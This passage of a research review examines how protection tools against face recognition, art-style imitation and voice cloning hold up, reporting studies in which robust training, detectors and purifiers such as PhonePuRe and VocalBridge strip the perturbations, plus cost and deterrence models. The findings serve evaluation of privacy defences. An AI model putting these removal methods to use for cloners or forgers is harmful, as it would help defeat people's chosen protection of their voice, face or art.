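| Dual Path Networks | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 44% |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The best available result rose from 8% to 57% in five years, although nobody was trying to defeat these perturbations. If cloning models become more robust in the same way, waiting would also help a cloner. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the perturbations near-ineffective against later models, but this is an overstatement, since the best model still lost 26 percentage points. Progress was also uneven. The 2019 models did no better than the best one from 2018, and two ResNeXt models from May 2019 that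 shared a design but not a training method scored 26% and 44%. The success of someone who waits therefore depends on how developers train their models as well as on the date.

### Training against the tool

The results are much clearer for a company that adapts. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the pictures of 265 people, half of those in FaceScrub, through the protection tools. They then fine-tuned the WebFace extractor to assign a person's original and perturbed pictures to the same identity. They could do this without knowing how the tools worked.

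Before this training, the error rate was between 55% and 77% for protected users, against 8% for unprotected ones. Afterwards, protected users were no harder to recognise than the average person. The training took 500 steps, and its effect carried over to people whose pictures were not in the training data and to PubFig, a different collection with more than 11,000 pictures of 150 celebrities. But the researchers started from an extractor that the Fawkes developers had already trained to resist perturbations in general, which may have made the training easier.

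The method of matching made little difference to this result. Fawkes's developers explain in *SoK*, their later survey, that they had expected companies to train a simple classifier on top of the embeddings. The tools misled such a classifier more often, causing error rates of 93% or more, compared with 73% to 77% under nearest-neighbour matching, but robust training brought the rate back to normal in both cases. The waiting tests used only nearest-neighbour matching, so they may understate how well Fawkes does against a simple classifier.

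A company may even train a model this way by accident. Some people will have both perturbed and unperturbed pictures online, because they forgot to protect a few or friends posted others. Training on both can teach a model to ignore the perturbation.

Companies can also detect protected pictures and discard them. The researchers fine-tuned a small image model on original and perturbed pictures of 25 people, then tested it on 20 others. Precision and recall were both 99.8% for each tool, so the detector found nearly all the perturbed pictures and rarely flagged an ordinary one. Weaker perturbations were only slightly harder to find, with recall of 98.4% at Fawkes's lowest setting. A detector trained on Fawkes also recognised LowKey's pictures with 99.4% accuracy, but one trained on LowKey found only 44% of Fawkes's pictures.

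Robust models are often less accurate, but a company can avoid this loss by keeping the robust model as a backup for pictures without a close match in the first model. With MagFace as the first model and a threshold that sent fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures to the robust one, the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and remained hard to mislead.

### Pictures that are already out

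The experiments also tested how well upgrading to a better tool protects a user. The researchers perturbed half of a user's pictures with Fawkes 0.3 and half with 1.0, then ran face recognition with Celeb1M. The error rate was 6%, compared with 100% with version 1.0 alone. Nearest-neighbour matching needs only one stored picture close to the new one, and the pictures perturbed with version 0.3 provided it.

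In another test, a single unperturbed picture among a user's perturbed ones also greatly weakened the protection. Fawkes's developers had foreseen the problem and proposed adding a second, invented identity to draw matches away from the user. They reported success rates above 80% even when half of the user's training pictures were unprotected.

*FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) proposed that other people help by uploading decoys, which are photos perturbed so that their embeddings resemble the user's. Helpers with the company's model needed two to four decoys for every unprotected photo. Without it, they needed more decoys and larger perturbations, but could still push Microsoft's identification rate below 10% under favourable settings.

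Radiya-Dixit and colleagues answer that the company can ignore everything posted after the first protection tools appeared and match new faces against older pictures. Decoys uploaded later would have no effect. Voice protection has the same problem, and it may be worse, because a zero-shot cloner may need only a few seconds of an old interview or video.

### Limits of the experiments and the developers' replies

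The researchers acknowledge that they used curated collections of pictures and only one protecting user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. Other choices favoured the user. All pictures were aligned and the same size, so the perturbation did not have to survive unknown cropping or resizing. The researchers also counted a match only if the right name came first, whereas police might accept a list of 50 candidates.

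The main result that doesn't fit the argument neatly is that LowKey worked against MagFace, a newer face model. CLIP did defeat LowKey, but CLIP differs from the usual face models in both architecture and training, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues knew of no face-recognition system built on it.

When Fawkes came out, Ben Zhao, one of its developers, told UChicago CS to expect "short term countermeasures" but a significant long-term role for such tools. The Fawkes team was more cautious in a later survey. They cited the 2021 paper without disputing its measurements, and accepted that new training methods or architectures can overcome protection even if nobody designs them for that purpose.

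The survey is more optimistic than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues about tools of this type. It calls them promising for long-term protection, provided users can corrupt all their pictures, including those that other people or cameras take. No existing tool meets that condition. LowKey's developers do not seem to have published a reply.

### Glaze and other tools for artists

Later researchers ran similar tests on tools that protect art from forgers who fine-tune an image generator on an artist's published work to produce new pictures in the same style. As in voice cloning, the model has to generate something convincing.

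Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on ten artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected works and had it produce pictures for ten prompts. Five people then compared each picture with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The judges would choose the picture from the model trained on protected work half the time if a tool had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

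Against Glaze, forgeries won about 30% of the comparisons even when the researchers made no attempt to remove the perturbation. The researchers calculated that the Glaze developers' own evaluation implied at most 10%. The best single removal method, called noisy upscaling, raised the median win rate above 40% for all three tools. It adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then applies an image-enlarging model trained to remove this kind of noise.

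The components of this method existed before the protection tools did, so the study shows that a forger could have succeeded from the start. It does not show whether waiting would help a forger. Hönig and colleagues found that version 2.0 of Glaze and an updated Mist, both released after their user study, did not stop the method either.

In a technical note, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant impact on version 1 and some on version 2.0. They objected that the attack replaces much of the original picture with a model's predictions, so removing more of the perturbation also removes more of the style. They saw the worst damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. After receiving the researchers' code, they added that it produced better images than their first reconstruction of the attack. They also released version 2.1, which better resists noisy upscaling,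 and said that artists would reprotect their images as needed.

According to Hönig and colleagues, the developers objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that the evaluation of IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, relied on automated scores and that the method worked poorly for artists who were not already famous. Hönig and colleagues therefore used human judges and included five contemporary artists. Noisy upscaling succeeded about as often for these artists (43.5%) as for historical painters (42.2%), which suggests that the generator was not just reproducing styles it had already learned. However, the judges were crowd workers, because most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part. Artists might notice losses of style that these judges missed.

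*GLEAN* (2024) soon challenged version 2.1 too, reporting promising results from a removal model trained on pictures that this version had protected.

### LightShed and Nightshade

The Glaze team also developed Nightshade, which perturbs pictures so that a generator trained on them learns false links between words and images. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues attacked Glaze and Nightshade much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had attacked Fawkes. Anyone can download the tools, so the researchers made their own protected pictures and trained a model on them.

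*LightShed* reports that the model identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), the model suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the patterns typical of perturbations, then estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. Foerster and colleagues add that a single model can recognise perturbations from different tools.

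Training against a tool does not always succeed, however. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) cleaned Mist-protected pictures with a version of LightShed that its developers had trained for Mist. People then compared pictures generated from the cleaned images with pictures generated from unprotected originals, and preferred the latter in more than 85% of cases.

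### General-purpose models as removal tools

The main finding of Pleimling and colleagues is that a forger may no longer need a method designed to remove protections. They gave ordinary image-editing models pictures protected by six schemes, which did not include Glaze or Nightshade, with a prompt such as "Denoise the image." Against Mist, the open model FLUX did better than INSIGHT, a purpose-built removal method. A classifier had Van Gogh's style among its three best guesses for 74.6% of the forgeries made after cleaning with FLUX, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT and 1.3% with the protection intact. The style was the first guess for only 4.1% of the FLUX forgeries, so they were far from perfect.

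The researchers ran several models on the same protected pictures, so their study is also relevant to whether an attacker gains by waiting for newer models. UnGANable stops face-editing software from reproducing a person's face. The other two schemes in the table add hidden marks. PRC marks generated pictures so that people can identify them later, and SIREN marks an artist's pictures so that the artist can tell whether someone trained a model on them. A high figure means that removal worked for UnGANable, while a low figure means that it worked for PRC and SIREN.

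| Model used for removal | Parameters | UnGANable: faces reproduced | PRC: marks still detected | SIREN: outputs still traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9 billion | 63% | 88% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6 billion | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | 78% | 26% | 0.1% |
| FLUX | 12 billion | 76% | 26% | 2% |

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protection. The oldest model was the weakest against all three schemes, but the newer ones do not follow a clear order. Blurring also reproduced 63% of the faces that UnGANable was protecting, as many as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did, so part of that scheme's failure is not due to progress in AI. Against PRC, blurring had no effect, and the newer models made a real difference.

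VINE, another hidden mark, held up better because it sits in the broad, slowly varying parts of a picture, which image models tend to preserve. FLUX lowered its detection rate only to 88%. But a scheme that withstands newer models can still fail against someone who studies it. The researchers noticed that VINE's marks gathered near the edges, and cropping away 0.7% of the picture cut detection to about 7%.

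The researchers also tried to account for removal in advance by running the removal model after each round of computing the perturbation. For UnGANable, they tested this on 17 pictures whose earlier protection had been removed, and only 17% withstood removal this time. For SIREN, the new marks were removed as completely as the old ones, even though the researchers knew which kind of removal to expect.

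## What happens when the cloner adapts?

A cloner who suspects that a recording is protected can try to remove the perturbation, then clone the cleaned recording with an existing model instead of waiting for a better one. Researchers originally developed this cleaning step, called purification, to defend recognition systems, for example to stop a hidden perturbation from making a voice assistant mishear a command.

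### Why a perturbation can come off while the voice stays

The most effective purifiers contain a generative model of speech trained on many clean recordings. Fan and colleagues use diffusion models, which learn to recover speech from recordings mixed with random noise. To purify a recording, the cloner adds random noise and has the model remove it. Because the model has learned to produce only clean speech, it rebuilds the speech and mostly leaves out the perturbation.

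Mixing noise into a clean recording x gives ax + bn, where n is random noise and the weights satisfy a² + b² = 1, so adding more noise leaves less of the recording. Mixing the same noise into the protected recording x + δ, where δ is the protective perturbation, gives ax + aδ + bn. The two mixtures differ only by aδ, and when the noise is much stronger than that, almost nothing in the mixture shows which recording it came from, so the model produces nearly the same speech from both.

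The noise also hides small details that distinguish one voice from another, so purification needs enough noise to mask the perturbation but not so much that it masks the voice. Such an amount is more likely to exist when the protector keeps δ small enough for listeners to tolerate.

Fan and colleagues measured this trade-off on recordings protected with AttackVC. For a perturbation of a given size, the acceptance rate first rose and then fell as they purified more strongly. Larger perturbations generally needed stronger purification. Too much purification blurred the recordings. In the cloning model's embeddings, recordings of different people moved closer together, and each recording moved away from its own clean version.

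The damage that purification does to a recording matters more to a cloner than to the people who invented purification, because copying a voice takes fine detail, while recognising a spoken command takes only coarse features of the sound. PhonePuRe, the purifier that Fan and colleagues built, therefore adds a second model to repair the damage. That model learns from pairs of recordings, one clean and the other the same recording after purification. Its training data contains no protected speech, but the repair still works on protected speech because protected and unprotected recordings have very similar embeddings after purification.

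The cloner therefore needs no examples of protected speech and does not have to know which tool the speaker used. PhonePuRe uses a transcript as a guide, because the perturbations distort the voice but leave the words largely intact. The transcript made only a small difference in the paper's tests.

### PhonePuRe against three protections

Fan and colleagues took five recordings from each of 25 speakers and protected them with AttackVC, AntiFake and VoiceGuard. VoiceGuard, a 2023 method, perturbs the waveform and uses a model of hearing to make the change hard to hear. They cloned the voices with six zero-shot models, three for text-to-speech and three for voice conversion, and checked the clones with two verification systems. The table gives the average acceptance rate for each system. AudioPure, from 2023, was the most effective of the five earlier purifiers they tried.

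| Protection | No purification | AudioPure | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| All three | 10% / 10% | 60% / 65% | 71% / 82% |

These conditions favoured the protector, because in most cases the researchers had computed the perturbation against the same model that then did the cloning, which a real protector could not do. AntiFake's acceptance rate before purification is higher than the others' only because its average includes two models whose encoders it had not targeted. Between 33% and 46% of those models' clones passed without purification. On the other four models, acceptance was about 3% before purification and 66% or 75% after it, depending on the verifier.

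PhonePuRe's first stage alone did no better than AudioPure, so the improvement comes from the repair. The repair made the most difference against AntiFake, which had held up best against the older purifiers. Even so, between 18% and 29% of clones still failed verification after PhonePuRe. Men's voices were somewhat easier to recover than women's (86% against 80% with one of the verifiers). Fan and colleagues suggest this is because women's voices contain more high-frequency detail, which is harder to separate from the perturbation.

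A telephone fraudster needs to fool a person, not software, so the researchers also ran a listening test. Twenty people each compared 40 real recordings with clones, judging whether the speaker was the same and how certain they were. Clones made from purified recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones, and PhonePuRe did better than the earlier purifiers. The 800 judgements were spread over several protections, purifiers and cloning models, so the test is better evidence that purification helps the cloner than of how much it helps.

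*TTS-Guard* reports a separate test of PhonePuRe, in which the purifier cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41% and SafeSpeech's from 95% to 49%. A second purifier cut the rates to 46% and 53%. The researchers used the comparison to show that their own method for identifying stolen models withstands purification better, but the AntiFake result agrees well with the original study by Fan and colleagues, which did not test SafeSpeech.

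Most of this evidence comes from English audiobook recordings, and PhonePuRe was trained on other speakers from the same collection. Fan and colleagues also tested a small batch of Russian speech, protected with AttackVC and cloned with one model. Purification raised acceptance from 21% to 98%, so the purifier does not depend heavily on the language it was trained on. Recordings from a noisy room or a compressed video could be harder to restore, although compression may also damage the perturbation.

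### A purifier trained on protected speech

PhonePuRe uses no knowledge of the protection. A cloner who has the protection tool can also use it to make training data, as the face-recognition company did when it ran Fawkes on other people's photos and trained its model on the results. In *VocalBridge*, Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala (2026) did the equivalent for voice. They protected recordings of 57 people, trained a purifier to turn each protected recording back into its clean original, and tested it on 93 other people. A cloner can do this without clean recordings of the target, because clean recordings of other people are enough and are easy to find.

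The test covered five protections (AttackVC, AntiFake, SafeSpeech, POP and GAN-ADV), six speech synthesizers and three verifiers. POP, an earlier method from the SafeSpeech team, also tries to leave a model nothing to learn from the recordings. GAN-ADV uses a trained network to generate the perturbation without a new search for each recording.

The main measure is the share of clones that a verifier rejected before purification and accepted afterwards. It leaves out clones that had already passed, so the figures are not comparable with the acceptance rates in the earlier table. The figures below are averages over all synthesizers and verifiers. For VocalBridge, they are for the stronger version, which estimates the speech sounds from the recording and needs no transcript.

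| Protection | VocalBridge | PhonePuRe |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | 45% | 16% |
| POP | 36% | 22% |
| GAN-ADV | 33% | 15% |
| AntiFake | 32% | 39% |
| SafeSpeech | 29% | 28% |

VocalBridge did best on AttackVC and clearly outperformed PhonePuRe against three of the five protections. PhonePuRe did better against AntiFake, even though only VocalBridge had been trained on protected speech.

PhonePuRe's results are harder to explain. In the study by Fan and colleagues, AttackVC was the easiest protection to remove, but here PhonePuRe restored far fewer AttackVC clones than AntiFake clones. The two studies used mostly different synthesizers and set their verifiers differently, and such choices evidently affect the percentages a good deal. Even within one study, VocalBridge got 49% of the rejected text-to-speech clones made from AntiFake recordings past one verifier and only 12% past another.

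A cloner whose clones pass a strict verifier only about 30% of the time can make several and keep the best. If each clone had an independent 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passed would be 83%. Clones of the same voice are not fully independent, so the real chance would be lower, though probably still well above 30%.

#### Removing a perturbation the purifier has never met

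The most important result for the future of these protections comes from a smaller experiment, in which Abbasihafshejani and colleagues trained a version of the purifier on GAN-ADV alone and tested it on the other four protections. It roughly matched the basic version, which was trained on all five, on AttackVC (41% against 42%) and POP (29% against 28%), but did worse on SafeSpeech (22% against 28%) and AntiFake (18% against 26%).

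The paper describes the two versions as closely aligned. That is fair for AttackVC and POP, but for AntiFake the narrower training reduced the number of successes by almost a third. Even so, a purifier trained on one protection removed part of every other. Similarly, a detector trained on photographs protected with Fawkes also recognised those protected with LowKey. A protector who switches to a new tool therefore cannot assume that purifiers trained on the old ones will fail.

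This also makes it less likely that secret random keys could make each speaker's perturbations different enough to defeat a trained purifier. Perturbations from two separately designed tools probably differ more than those from one tool with two random keys. None of the five tools was designed to prevent this kind of generalisation, so a scheme that was might still do better.

### When cleaning fails

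Some studies found that protections survived cleaning. In their benchmark of 18 zero-shot models, Jin and colleagues protected recordings with SPEC, the method at the core of SafeSpeech, then applied DEMUCS, a widely used program for removing background noise. The denoiser slightly reduced the distortion for some models, but in most cases the clones still sounded less natural, and less like the speaker, than clones made from clean recordings. Jin and colleagues conclude that naive denoising generally does not defeat this protection.

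In *SpeechShield* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion using a later version of the same denoiser. They fine-tuned a text-to-speech model on recordings of one speaker. With SafeSpeech, the clone's word error rate was 91%, and denoising lowered it to 32%. They consider the perturbation removed.

A broader test in the same study narrows the disagreement. Denoising lowered SafeSpeech's word error rate from about 97% to 51% but barely changed speaker similarity, which rose from 0.29 to 0.30, so it restored the words much more than the voice. Some of the remaining difference may be because Jin and colleagues cloned from a short clip, while Liu and colleagues trained on many recordings.

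Xu reports a stronger result for Silence-the-Mimic. Xu put protected recordings through four simple operations before cloning: storing the samples less precisely, lowering the sampling rate and raising it again, weakening some frequencies, and rebuilding the sound from its mel-spectrogram. A verifier rejected 98.8% of the clones without this processing and between 91.2% and 99.6% with it. Xu tested only one verifier and one cloning model, and that model's encoder had also been used to compute the perturbation.

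High rejection after such processing is weak evidence that a protection would survive a learned purifier. A filter removes the same frequencies from every recording, whether they contain speech or perturbation, but a generative model that has learned the patterns of speech can rebuild them and discard other patterns in the same frequency range.

In experiments by Fan and colleagues, on average at most about a quarter of the clones were accepted after the simple operations they tried, compared with 71% or 82% after PhonePuRe. Filtering out the lowest and highest frequencies of AntiFake recordings lowered acceptance, from 15% to 13% and from 16% to 5%. A test using only that filter would have made AntiFake look robust, but PhonePuRe raised acceptance to 66% and 76%.

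Using rejection as the measure is also a problem in this example, because the processing may damage the voice enough that a verifier rejects the clone even if the perturbation did not survive. Xu's figures cover only protected recordings, so they do not separate these rejections from those caused by the perturbation.

How Silence-the-Mimic would fare against PhonePuRe or VocalBridge is an open question. Its main advantage is that its perturbation is quieter than AntiFake's, which makes the recordings more pleasant to hear. But a quieter perturbation could also be easier to remove, because less noise is enough to drown it out.

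### Protecting against a known purifier

A protector who knows which purifier the cloner will use can include it when computing the perturbation and search for one that still disrupts cloning after purification. Fan and colleagues tested this with full knowledge of both PhonePuRe and the cloning model.

Adjusting the perturbation is difficult because a diffusion model processes the recording in many steps. The protector has to trace the effect of each small change through all of them, which takes a lot of memory and can give useless results. The researchers used two approximations. In the first, they passed the recording through the purifier but calculated the next adjustment as if the purifier had changed nothing. In the second, they calculated the effect more carefully, but only for PhonePuRe's first stage.

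Neither approximation helped much. Even when the researchers averaged the first one over 15 random runs of the purifier, more than 80% of the clones passed verification, compared with 94% when the protector had ignored purification. They tried this with one protection, AttackVC, and one cloning model. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues ran a similar test on VocalBridge with another cloning model, and the share of clones that passed stayed above 75%.

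These failures may be due to the approximations rather than to any lasting strength of purifiers. Fan and colleagues point out that better methods have defeated diffusion-based purifiers for images, and that some of these methods could be adapted to sound, for example by processing long recordings in pieces. A protector may therefore eventually be able to defeat PhonePuRe.

But in the experiment, the protector designs the perturbation after studying the finished purifier. A published perturbation that withstands PhonePuRe would still have to withstand later purifiers.

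### Perturbing the voice itself

Another reply is to make the perturbation harder to separate from speech. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier perturbations are easy to remove because they leave the most important features of a voice almost untouched. When someone speaks a vowel, the vocal folds vibrate at a basic rate, heard as pitch, and produce harmonics at multiples of that rate. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequency ranges, called formants, which determine the vowel and help identify the speaker. If the added noise leaves these features intact, a denoiser can use them to reconstruct the original speech.

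SpeechShield therefore concentrates its changes on these features. It disturbs the energy at the harmonics, but when that was the only change, denoisers could restore them from the rest of the sound. So it also raises the spectral flatness, which is the geometric mean of the strengths of all frequency bands divided by their arithmetic mean. Flatness equals 1 when every band is equally strong and is much lower when a few bands stand out, as they do in a vowel. Raising it fills the gaps between the harmonics, which leaves a denoiser less of a pattern to work from.

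SpeechShield held up better against purification than earlier designs. Before purification, clones made from its protected recordings had a word error rate of 95% and a speaker similarity of 0.11. Four learned cleaning methods left similarity at 0.18 or below. PhonePuRe, the most effective method, lowered the word error rate to 71% and raised similarity to 0.27. After PhonePuRe, clones had a word error rate of 45% and a similarity of 0.39 with SafeSpeech, and 25% and 0.51 with AntiFake.

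Clones with a word error rate of 71% would be of little use for fraud. The similarity of 0.27 is less reassuring, since it is above the threshold of 0.25 that Fan and colleagues use with a speaker encoder of the same type. If the two set-ups are comparable, some of these clones would pass as the speaker despite the garbled words.

The robustness tests also favoured SpeechShield in two ways. The cloner fine-tuned BERT-VITS2, the same model used as the surrogate, and the purifiers were not built to counter SpeechShield. A cloner with access to the tool could train a purifier on its output, as Abbasihafshejani and colleagues did with five other protections. The purifier would then learn to remove SpeechShield's patterns, though it might not be able to remove them fully, because the perturbation overlaps with the features the purifier has to restore.

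This robustness lowers sound quality. At the standard strength, software rated the naturalness of SpeechShield recordings at 2.12, compared with 3.23 for recordings with random noise. A weaker setting raised the rating to 2.52, but it also raised the similarity of the clones from 0.11 to 0.24, before any purification. The loss of quality may be acceptable for a voice message, but less so for a singer or an audiobook narrator. The tool can also run during a live broadcast, where listeners may tolerate more distortion.

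Programs like DEMUCS are built to remove background noise like SceneGuard's, and developers already train some cloning models to work from noisy recordings. SceneGuard's audible noise is less obviously a protection, so a cloner might not think to remove it. However, SceneGuard barely lowered speaker similarity in zero-shot cloning, so it has little protection to lose there.

### From release to defeat

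The table lists the protections in the two purification studies, the date each appeared, and the first published study to defeat it by purification. Fan and colleagues describe their work as the first to explore this weakness in protections against voice cloning. Abbasihafshejani and colleagues knew of no earlier purifier designed for this purpose.

| Protection | Released | First published defeat | Result |
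|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVC | 2020 | Fan and colleagues, July 2025 | 75% / 86% of clones accepted |
| VoiceGuard | August 2023 | Fan and colleagues, July 2025 | 72% / 83% of clones accepted |
| AntiFake | November 2023 | Fan and colleagues, July 2025 | 66% / 76% of clones accepted |
| GAN-ADV | 2024 | Abbasihafshejani and colleagues, January 2026 | 33% of rejected clones accepted |
| POP | by 2024 | Abbasihafshejani and colleagues, January 2026 | 36% of rejected clones accepted |
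| SafeSpeech | 2025 | Abbasihafshejani and colleagues, January 2026 | 29% of rejected clones accepted |

The last three defeats are only partial, because most of the rejected clones still failed. *TTS-Guard* later tested SafeSpeech and found a larger effect, a drop of almost half in the protection rate.

The gaps between the dates, from a few months to about five years, show how long it took someone to publish a test, not how long the protections worked. AudioPure appeared in 2023, the same year as VoiceGuard and AntiFake. Fan and colleagues retrained it on audiobook speech, and in their experiments it was enough to get about two thirds of VoiceGuard clones and more than 40% of AntiFake clones accepted. A cloner would have had some work to do, but much of what they needed was available almost as soon as the recordings were, as with Glaze.

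The newer protections help only with recordings that are not yet public. Anyone who saved an interview protected with AntiFake in November 2023 can still run it through PhonePuRe. New recordings protected with SpeechShield will have to withstand purifiers that developers train after studying it.

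## Does protection raise the cloner's costs or deter?

A determined cloner can run a protected recording through a purifier like PhonePuRe, but many people who clone a voice without permission are probably not that determined. Ben Zhao, who helped develop Fawkes, Glaze and Nightshade, defends AntiFake on these grounds in Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice*. Zhao expects fraudsters to keep finding ways around AntiFake, but thinks it can confine cloning to "a smaller group of highly motivated individuals with significant resources". Zhao argues that making cloning harder will reduce the number of voice scams and school bullying clips.

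Much of security works by deterring attackers without stopping all of them. A bicycle lock stops most people who would ride off on an unlocked bike, though not a thief with an angle grinder. By this standard, a perturbation succeeds if it makes cloning enough trouble that many people give up, even if some future models can defeat it.

Yu and colleagues make a similar argument for AntiFake, counting the human time a cloner needs as well as the computing. They simulated an attacker who repeatedly alters a protected recording, clones it, and uses a verification system and human ratings to choose the next change. They ran up to 10,000 rounds on each of 100 samples. When the attacker could see the verifier's confidence score, three clones passed, after 7,967, 8,615 and 9,034 rounds. No clones passed when the attacker saw only "accept" or "reject". Yu and colleagues accept that the search would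 always succeed with unlimited attempts, and suggest that verification services limit attempts and hide their scores.

Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's designers, entered a similar proposal, DeFake, in a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) competition for ideas against harmful voice cloning. DeFake was one of three winners that shared $35,000 in April 2024. The FTC said DeFake's perturbations make accurate cloning "more difficult" and that the competition had produced no single solution.

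In the *DeFake* entry, Zhang argues that filtering strong enough to break the protection also ruins the recording for cloning. That is true of simple filters, but learned purifiers largely avoid the problem. Zhang also says that developers cannot easily patch AI models' vulnerability to perturbations. This may be true of new perturbations, but a cloner only needs a model that resists the one already in the recording.

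The developers of the art tools make more modest claims. The Glaze team calls its tool "not a permanent solution" and hopes it will protect artists until legal and regulatory efforts take hold. It keeps the code closed to "raise the bar for adaptive attacks". Nightshade's developers, quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), say it puts "a small incremental price" on every picture a company takes without permission. They want to make unlicensed training expensive enough that companies consider paying artists instead.

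### The cheapest way around

A cloner needs only one way around the protection, so the added cost is that of the cheapest:

added cost = min(W, P, M, U)

A cloner with a protected recording can wait for a better model, purify the recording, try another existing model, or find an unprotected recording of the same person. Making purification a hundred times harder adds nothing to the cloner's work if a single web search turns up an unprotected clip.

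Each of these should be the cost of a usable clone, which is the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, three successes took about 996,000 rounds, or about 332,000 each. If a round took one second on a graphics card rented at $2 an hour (both invented figures), a success would cost about $184, plus the human listeners' time. That would be a serious barrier to a cloner with no cheaper method, but PhonePuRe gets most clones past a verifier without any such search, so P is probably far lower.

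P also tends to fall over time. Someone has to pay to develop and train a purifier, but once the code is public, others pay only to run it. If development costs F and people use the purifier for n clones, each clone's share of that cost is F/n. Keeping a protection tool's code closed may raise F, though a cloner who can run the tool can collect examples of its output and train on them.

A protector can raise M by computing the perturbation against more encoders. When Yu and colleagues used only the AdaIN encoder, a verifier rejected 99.6% of the clones from a synthesizer that used AdaIN, but none of those from YourTTS or ElevenLabs. A cloner could have defeated that protection by switching models. When they used all four of AntiFake's encoders, the verifier rejected 97.7% of the ElevenLabs clones. The extra encoders also lowered the predicted quality of the protected recordings from 3.84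 to 3.37 out of 5.

Xu later tested ElevenLabs using surrogates that appear to contain three of AntiFake's four encoders. Verifiers rejected 81.8% of clones made from AntiFake recordings, compared with 90.6% when Yu and colleagues used those three encoders. The studies used different verifiers and clips, so the lower figure doesn't show that ElevenLabs had become more resistant. Xu's verifiers rejected 71.5% of clones made from Silence-the-Mimic recordings, which sound much better than AntiFake's. If attempts were independent, a cloner would need on average five or six tries to pass with AntiFake and three or four with Silence-the-Mimic.

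Waiting costs little because storing a recording is almost free. The delay matters mainly to a cloner who needs the voice soon, and such a cloner is likely to choose one of the other three options.

### Computing time on both sides

Xu timed several protections on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. The ranges below cover four cloning models, with the perturbation computed against one model's encoder at a time. The last column is for an hour of speech, assuming the card processes it as 720 five-second utterances, one after another.

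| Method | Rounds | Seconds per utterance | Card time for an hour of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence-the-Mimic | 80 | 1–4 | 12–48 minutes |
| AntiFake, short run | 80 | 3–5 | 31–61 minutes |
| AntiFake, standard run | 1,000 | 38–58 | 8–12 hours |
| VoiceGuard | 4,500 | 31–156 | 6–31 hours |

Yu and colleagues reported three minutes or more per sample for AntiFake, but they ran it on a slower card and against four encoders, which probably explains much of the difference. In Xu's tests, the longer AntiFake run did not give stronger protection. The short run led to more rejections on all four models with two of the three verifiers. The long run gave better-sounding recordings.

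At the invented price of $2 an hour, a standard AntiFake run would cost about $15 to $23 for an hour of speech. A professional narrator could afford that, but might lack the necessary skills or hardware. Scientific American reported that AntiFake could protect short recordings, but that people needed programming skills to extend it to longer recordings or music. In a usability test by Yu and colleagues, 24 participants gave the tool an average of 87.6 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, so it seems easy enough to use on short clips. The Glaze team found that many artists worked on mobile devices and few had powerful graphics cards. The team now runs a free web service on rented computers, paid for with research grants.

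Xu timed the protections but not their removal. Purifiers like PhonePuRe and VocalBridge apply an already trained model, whereas AntiFake and VoiceGuard search for a new perturbation for each recording. Even if purifying a clip took three minutes on the same card, it would cost 10 cents. A protector also has to treat everything they publish, while a cloner can purify only the ten seconds that sound best.

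### How little clean speech a cloner needs

In the benchmark by Jin and colleagues, most of the gain from a longer reference recording came within the first 8 to 12 seconds. Strong models such as CosyVoice 2, Higgs Audio and MGM-Omni continued to benefit from longer clips. Others, including StyleTTS2 and OZSpeech, gained little similarity even from long ones.

This makes it very hard for a protector to keep U high. Suppose a podcaster has published 100 hours of speech and protects 99.99% of it. The remaining 0.01% is 36 seconds, about three times what a cloner needs for a good result.

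Many people have also published their voice already. Scientific American notes that anyone who sends even occasional voice messages has provided more than enough material. But voice messages are often private, so a stranger may not be able to get them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people do not control every recording of themselves, and recommend removing name tags and using privacy laws to limit what is available. They add that a cloner may struggle to link an untagged recording to a particular person. This makes cloning harder when the target is a private individual, but not when it is a politician or an actor.

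Artists have the same problem. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the Glaze tool, acknowledges that a forger can imitate a style from works collected before the tool existed. To protect those works, artists have to rely on image sites to remove them or offer an opt-out. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that even a perfect protection tool would come too late for most people, because their photos are already online.

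Yu and colleagues also assume that the cloner cannot record the target directly, as does Xu. A fraudster can often do so by phoning the target and asking a few survey questions. The recording would be of telephone quality, but perturbations in the protector's published files would not affect it. People with little or no speech online who protect everything from the start are best placed to keep U high.

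### Mass fraud and the chosen victim

Whether an added cost would stop a fraudster depends on how it compares with the return from an average attempt. Suppose, using invented figures, that a successful fraud brings in $500 and 1% of attempts succeed, so the average attempt returns $5. If the victim's recording is protected and purifying it costs 10 cents, the return falls to $4.90.

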